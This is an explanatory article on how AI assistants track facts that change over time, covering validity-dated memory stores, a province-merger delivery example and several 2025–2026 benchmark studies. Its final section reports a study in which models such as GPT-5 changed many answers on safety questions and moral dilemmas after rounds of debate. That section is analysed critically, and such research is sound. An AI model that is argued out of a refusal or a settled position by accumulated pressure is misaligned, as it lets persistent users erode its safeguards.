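Some memory systems for AI assistants now use this design. *Less Context, More Accuracy* (2026) describes one in which every fact has both times and a pointer to the fact it replaced. Simpler systems only stamp each note with a time, and *Time and Space* (2026) points out that this is different from the period in which a fact holds. A note from March that places a customer in "Thuận Giao, Bình Dương" would look four months old in July, but nothing in it would show that the province had changed.

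### One question from start to finish

Suppose that the clerk entered the transfer on time, and a customer writes on 2 July 2025, "I'm in Thuận Giao, Bình Dương. Which province goes on the label?" The assistant could answer in four steps:

1. Read the context. The software reads the clock and sets the lookup date to 2 July 2025.
2. Filter by validity. It finds the rows for Thuận Giao and keeps only those that are true on that date and that nobody has withdrawn. This leaves Ho Chi Minh City.
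3. Pass the facts to the model. The software adds the remaining row to the prompt, and the model writes a reply.
4. Check the answer. A program compares the province in the reply with the row, and asks for a new reply if they differ.

The clock and the filter supply the context index that the model lacks, because changing the lookup date is enough to select a different row. When Bắc Ninh became a centrally run city in 2026, a clerk could have recorded the change by adding an end date to one row and creating another.

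The model may still be needed at every step. The lookup date is usually today, but a customer may ask about "the flat I sold last spring", and something has to turn that into a date. *Graph-based Agent Memory* (2026) describes a similar problem with "last Friday", whose meaning depends on when the person wrote it. The software must also match a possibly misspelled ward to an entry before filtering. If the reform divided that ward, the assistant has to ask where the house is.

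The model can also ignore the row and copy the province from the customer's message. The check will catch this error in a one-line reply, but catching it is harder in a paragraph that explains the merger, because both province names belong there.

The software, rather than the model, should check the date, because most of the models that Phan and Nguyen tested without reasoning never called the date tool.

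### Why the filter comes before the model

A model given every version of a fact and left to choose the newest can still give an outdated answer. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave two models numbered statements and told them that higher numbers replaced lower ones. Both models answered all 74 questions correctly when they saw the current answer and three unrelated statements. When the researchers replaced one unrelated statement with the outdated answer, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for Qwen3-14B, and every error was the outdated answer.

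The current answers in this test were invented, and the outdated ones often matched common knowledge. For the question of who wrote *The Marriage of Figaro*, the outdated answer was Pierre Beaumarchais, the real author, and the current one was Thomas Kyd. The models may therefore have tended to give the answers they had learned in training, wherever those appeared in the list. A delivery assistant has the same problem, because its weights may favour Bình Dương. The researchers also used these 74 questions to develop their prompt, and they tested only two fairly small models from one family.

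Checking passages for relevance doesn't filter out outdated facts, because "Thuận Giao is in Bình Dương" is as relevant to the customer's question as the current row. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* reports that using a language model to check relevance did not remove outdated facts and made answers about eight times slower.

### Medical guidelines that replace one another

Medical guidelines would suit a store with validity periods, because professional societies issue dated versions. Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, measured how well models do without such a store. Their test, TempoMed-Bench, has 721 multiple-choice questions on points where a society's newer guideline differs from its older one. The options are the newer recommendation, the older one, two other plausible treatments or findings, and "I don't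 know".

The table shows the percentage of each kind of answer when the models answered from their weights alone.

| Model | Current | Outdated | Other wrong | "I don't know" | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.7 | 15.1 | 2.9 | 2.5 | 8.9 |
| GPT-4o | 45.0 | 7.6 | 1.7 | 36.7 | 9.1 |
| MedGemma-27B | 53.7 | 15.6 | 6.3 | 24.4 | 0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.9 | 25.3 | 14.0 | 5.6 | 0.2 |

GPT-5 chose the outdated recommendation five times as often as the two other wrong options together, so most of its wrong choices had once been right. GPT-4o gave fewer outdated answers mainly because it declined to answer so many questions. When it chose either the older or the newer guideline, it chose the older one 14% of the time, compared with 18% for GPT-5.

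These questions named the year of the newer guideline. When Guan and colleagues changed it to the year of the older one, the models' accuracy fell to between 25% and 54% of its previous level. This is the reverse of the Vietnamese results, where most models favoured the old provinces, possibly because some of the "newer" guidelines date from as early as 2008, so the training data may include many years of text that follows them. Accuracy on current recommendations also fell gradually as the guidelines became more recent, with no sharp drop at the training cutoff.

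Guan and colleagues then tested whether models knew when each recommendation had changed. For every year from 2000 to 2026, they asked whether a model agreed with the newer statement and with the older one. Ideally, it would switch from the older to the newer in the year of the change. GPT-5 did this for 3.6% of the pairs, preferred the newer statement in every year for 12.7%, and switched in the wrong year for 5.5%. Its answers for the other 78.2% showed no consistent pattern.

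This may make GPT-5 look worse than it is. The percentages are consistent with a sample of only 55 pairs, and each pair required 54 answers. If one wrong answer spoils the pattern, a model that is right 98% of the time, with independent errors, would produce a perfect pattern for only about a third of the pairs. The ideal pattern also requires the model to agree with the older statement in years before the older guideline existed. Even so, a store with two dated rows would make none of these mistakes.

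Search tools sometimes improved GPT-5's accuracy. With ToolUniverse, a collection of scientific tools, accuracy rose from 79.7% to 85.3% on current recommendations and from 37.7% to 51.9% on past ones. With Biomni, a biomedical research agent, accuracy fell to 76.6% on current recommendations and rose to 43.6% on past ones. GPT-4.1's accuracy changed by less than 4 points in every case. GPT-5's starting score here is 9 points higher than in the main test, so these changes can be compared only with each other.

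In one failure that Guan and colleagues examined, the tools found the right guideline, but a web search added other documents, and the model answered incorrectly. They suspect that conflicting documents caused many of the errors. A validity filter could have removed the superseded versions, but the researchers did not test one.

### Facts that become obsolete without a contradiction

A validity filter works only if somebody enters the date a fact stops being true, and often nobody does this for the things an assistant remembers about its user. Suppose Anna has told her assistant that she lives in Boston, trains at a gym near her flat, has a 25-minute commute and wants reminders in Eastern Time. Later she mentions setting up the electricity in her new flat in Denver. Nothing she wrote contradicts the notes about her gym, commute or time zone, but all three are dependent facts that may have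 changed. Her birthday and nut allergy are unchanged facts.

Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, wrote 400 scenarios of this kind with the help of language models, and experts reviewed them. Each scenario contains an old remark and a newer one within up to 150,000 tokens of conversation. In half of them, both remarks concern the same fact, such as the user's city. In the rest, the newer remark reports a change in one fact that makes another obsolete, as when a user who said they cycle to work later mentions breaking a leg.

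Each scenario has three questions. In the cycling example, the first is whether the user still cycles to work. The second is a request for a maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day", and the third is a request for a commuting plan that doesn't mention the bike or the leg. Each cell in the table gives two percentages of correct answers, the first for cases where both remarks concerned the same fact and the second for cases where the change affected a dependent fact.

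| System | Direct question | Question that assumes the old fact | Ordinary request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92, 69 | 30, 14 | 71, 55 | 55.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35, 9 | 2, 2 | 29, 17 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30, 9.5 | 0, 0 | 11, 1.5 | 8.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini with LightMem | 52.5, 21.5 | 1, 0.5 | 23.5, 7.5 | 17.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMem | 91, 89 | 78, 75 | 32, 43 | 68.0 |

Gemini usually identified a fact as out of date when asked directly, but often accepted questions that assumed the fact was still true. Customers regularly ask such questions, for example by giving an old address.

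LightMem, a system that stores and retrieves notes for a model, helped only a little. It found the old note corresponding to a new remark in 60.5% of cases, but marked only 3.3% of those notes for an update. Two other memory systems, Zep and mem-0, scored slightly below GPT-4o-mini on its own.

Chao and colleagues built CUPMem to settle such conflicts when a remark arrives instead of when somebody asks a question. It searches for notes that the remark could affect and marks each one as current, outdated, replaced or unknown. This made the model much better at rejecting old assumptions. But it did worse than Gemini on ordinary requests, so blocking an outdated fact did not always lead to useful advice based on the new one.

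Some scenarios are ambiguous. In one, a user who had settled in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot during relentless dry heat. The expected conclusion is that the user has moved, but they could be on holiday. It would be sensible for an assistant to keep Portland as the home address and ask whether the user had moved, although this test might count that response as wrong.

*MEME* (Jung, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2026) avoided much of this ambiguity by stating the dependencies in the conversation. A user might say which medicine to switch to if a doctor diagnoses high blood pressure, and later mention that diagnosis. The assistant should then name the new medicine. If no rule supplies a new value, it should say it is uncertain. A system got credit only if it had also answered correctly before the change. Six memory systems averaged 3% on questions with a rule and 1% on those without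 one.

Lost notes were only part of the problem, because GPT-4.1-mini still scored just 3% and 4% when it received the whole conversation. In a smaller test, the researchers told the answering model to find the rule and check whether the condition had changed before answering, which raised one search-based system's scores to 34% and 41%. The model often had the information it needed but did not combine it without instructions.

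The best memory system used Claude Opus 4.7 to keep all its notes in one file. Opus recorded what each fact depended on and updated the dependent facts when a change arrived. The system scored 32% with a rule and 59% without one. It cost about $4.54 per conversation, compared with $0.065 for the same system using GPT-4.1-mini. But with Opus, its score for recalling a fact's history fell from 70% to 20%, perhaps because it replaced old values in the file.

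### Overwriting, dating and working facts out again

*Is Agent Memory a Database?* (2026) describes two common ways to handle a conflict. Mem0 overwrites or deletes the old note, while Zep keeps it and records when it stopped being valid. A third way is to work out the dependent notes again. The methods would give different answers after Anna's move:

| Method | Where did Anna live in March? | Which gym does she use now? |
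|---|---|---|
| Overwriting | No record | The one in Boston |
| Dating | Boston | The one in Boston |
| Re-deriving | Boston, if the store keeps old versions | Unknown until she says |

Putting dates on facts is clearly better than overwriting them for answering questions about the past, but neither method changes the note about the gym. Zep marks links as ended one at a time, so ending "Anna lives in Boston" doesn't affect other notes.

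Some dependent facts don't need a note. The assistant can work out Anna's time zone from her city whenever it sends a reminder, just as a program can build a written address from the ward and the date. But no formula connects her home to her gym, so the store has to record that her choice of gym depends on where she lives.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not*, built StateGraph, a system that tries to find these dependencies in conversations. It proposes pairs of notes that may be connected, and a language model judges whether the second would still hold if the first were false. If the first note later stops being true, StateGraph withdraws the second unless something else supports it. A truth maintenance system follows similar links, but gets them from the program instead of finding them.

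Wang and colleagues scored how well each system identified the notes that a change made obsolete, penalizing both missed notes and wrongly withdrawn ones. StateGraph scored 82.7 out of 100 for notes one step from the change and 75.1 for notes three or more steps away. The researchers' version of CUPMem scored 75.8 and 49.1. StateGraph's rate of wrong withdrawals was 5.2%, but rose to 25.0% when the researchers made it withdraw every connected note it reached.

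That increase is good evidence that an assistant shouldn't discard everything connected with Anna's old city. The comparison with CUPMem is less certain. The researchers wrote all 50 test cases themselves, and only ten had the longest chains. They also did not record how many times they ran each system. StateGraph's initial search found only 62.5% of the real dependencies, and the same language model helps both propose and check the links. *PACMI* (2026) uses a larger set of 100 cases, each with a related fact that should survive the change and a question about the past.

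*MemShift* (2026) reports that a language model loses information when it re-derives notes. It also reports that the sources cited when a note was first written are not a reliable list of what the note depends on. For example, the note about Anna's commute may cite the message in which she wrote "25 minutes" but not the one with her address. A program that re-derived only the notes citing her old address would miss this note.

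### Opinions that shift during a conversation

Long conversations can also change answers that should have stayed the same. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models to choose between two opposing positions, gave them something to discuss or read, and then repeated the question. After ten rounds of debate with another model about moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 had changed 54.7% of its answers and Claude Sonnet 4 24.9%.

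The date, place and rules were the same for both questions, and only the text accumulated in the prompt had changed. The answers should therefore stay the same, like the unedited facts in an editing experiment. If an assistant refuses a dangerous request at the start of a conversation, ten rounds of argument should not make it agree.

However, the 54.7% doesn't show that more than half of GPT-5's beliefs are unstable, because the researchers chose safety questions on which the two models had disagreed and dilemmas on which models often disagree. The measure also counts changes where an argument may have given GPT-5 a good reason to change its answer. A model that was almost undecided could switch by chance, but chance seems unlikely to explain all the switches, since GPT-5's answers moved an average of 29.2 points away from its original side on a scale from 0 to 100.

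The models' stated opinions also changed early in the conversations, so "drift" may be a misleading word for those changes. Their behavior, such as which tool they chose for a task, changed more as the conversations continued.

Without an opponent, the effect was much smaller. After reading long political texts, GPT-5 changed 13.5% of its answers to political survey questions and Grok 4 changed 27.2%. GPT-5 changed 1.7% after doing its own research. Hiding the sentences most closely related to a survey question did not consistently reduce the changes, which suggests that a text's general slant matters as well as its arguments. But each of those comparisons is based on only about 30 answers.

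Geng and colleagues repeated the questions immediately, so their results don't show how long the changes last. Because the weights stay the same throughout, a new conversation with an empty prompt should start from the original opinions, but an assistant with memory may carry the old conversation into the new one.

They also tested opinions rather than facts such as Thuận Giao's province. A database can store the province, but not the answer to a moral dilemma. The software can look up the province before every reply, and the stored value will not change even if a customer insists on Bình Dương twenty times.
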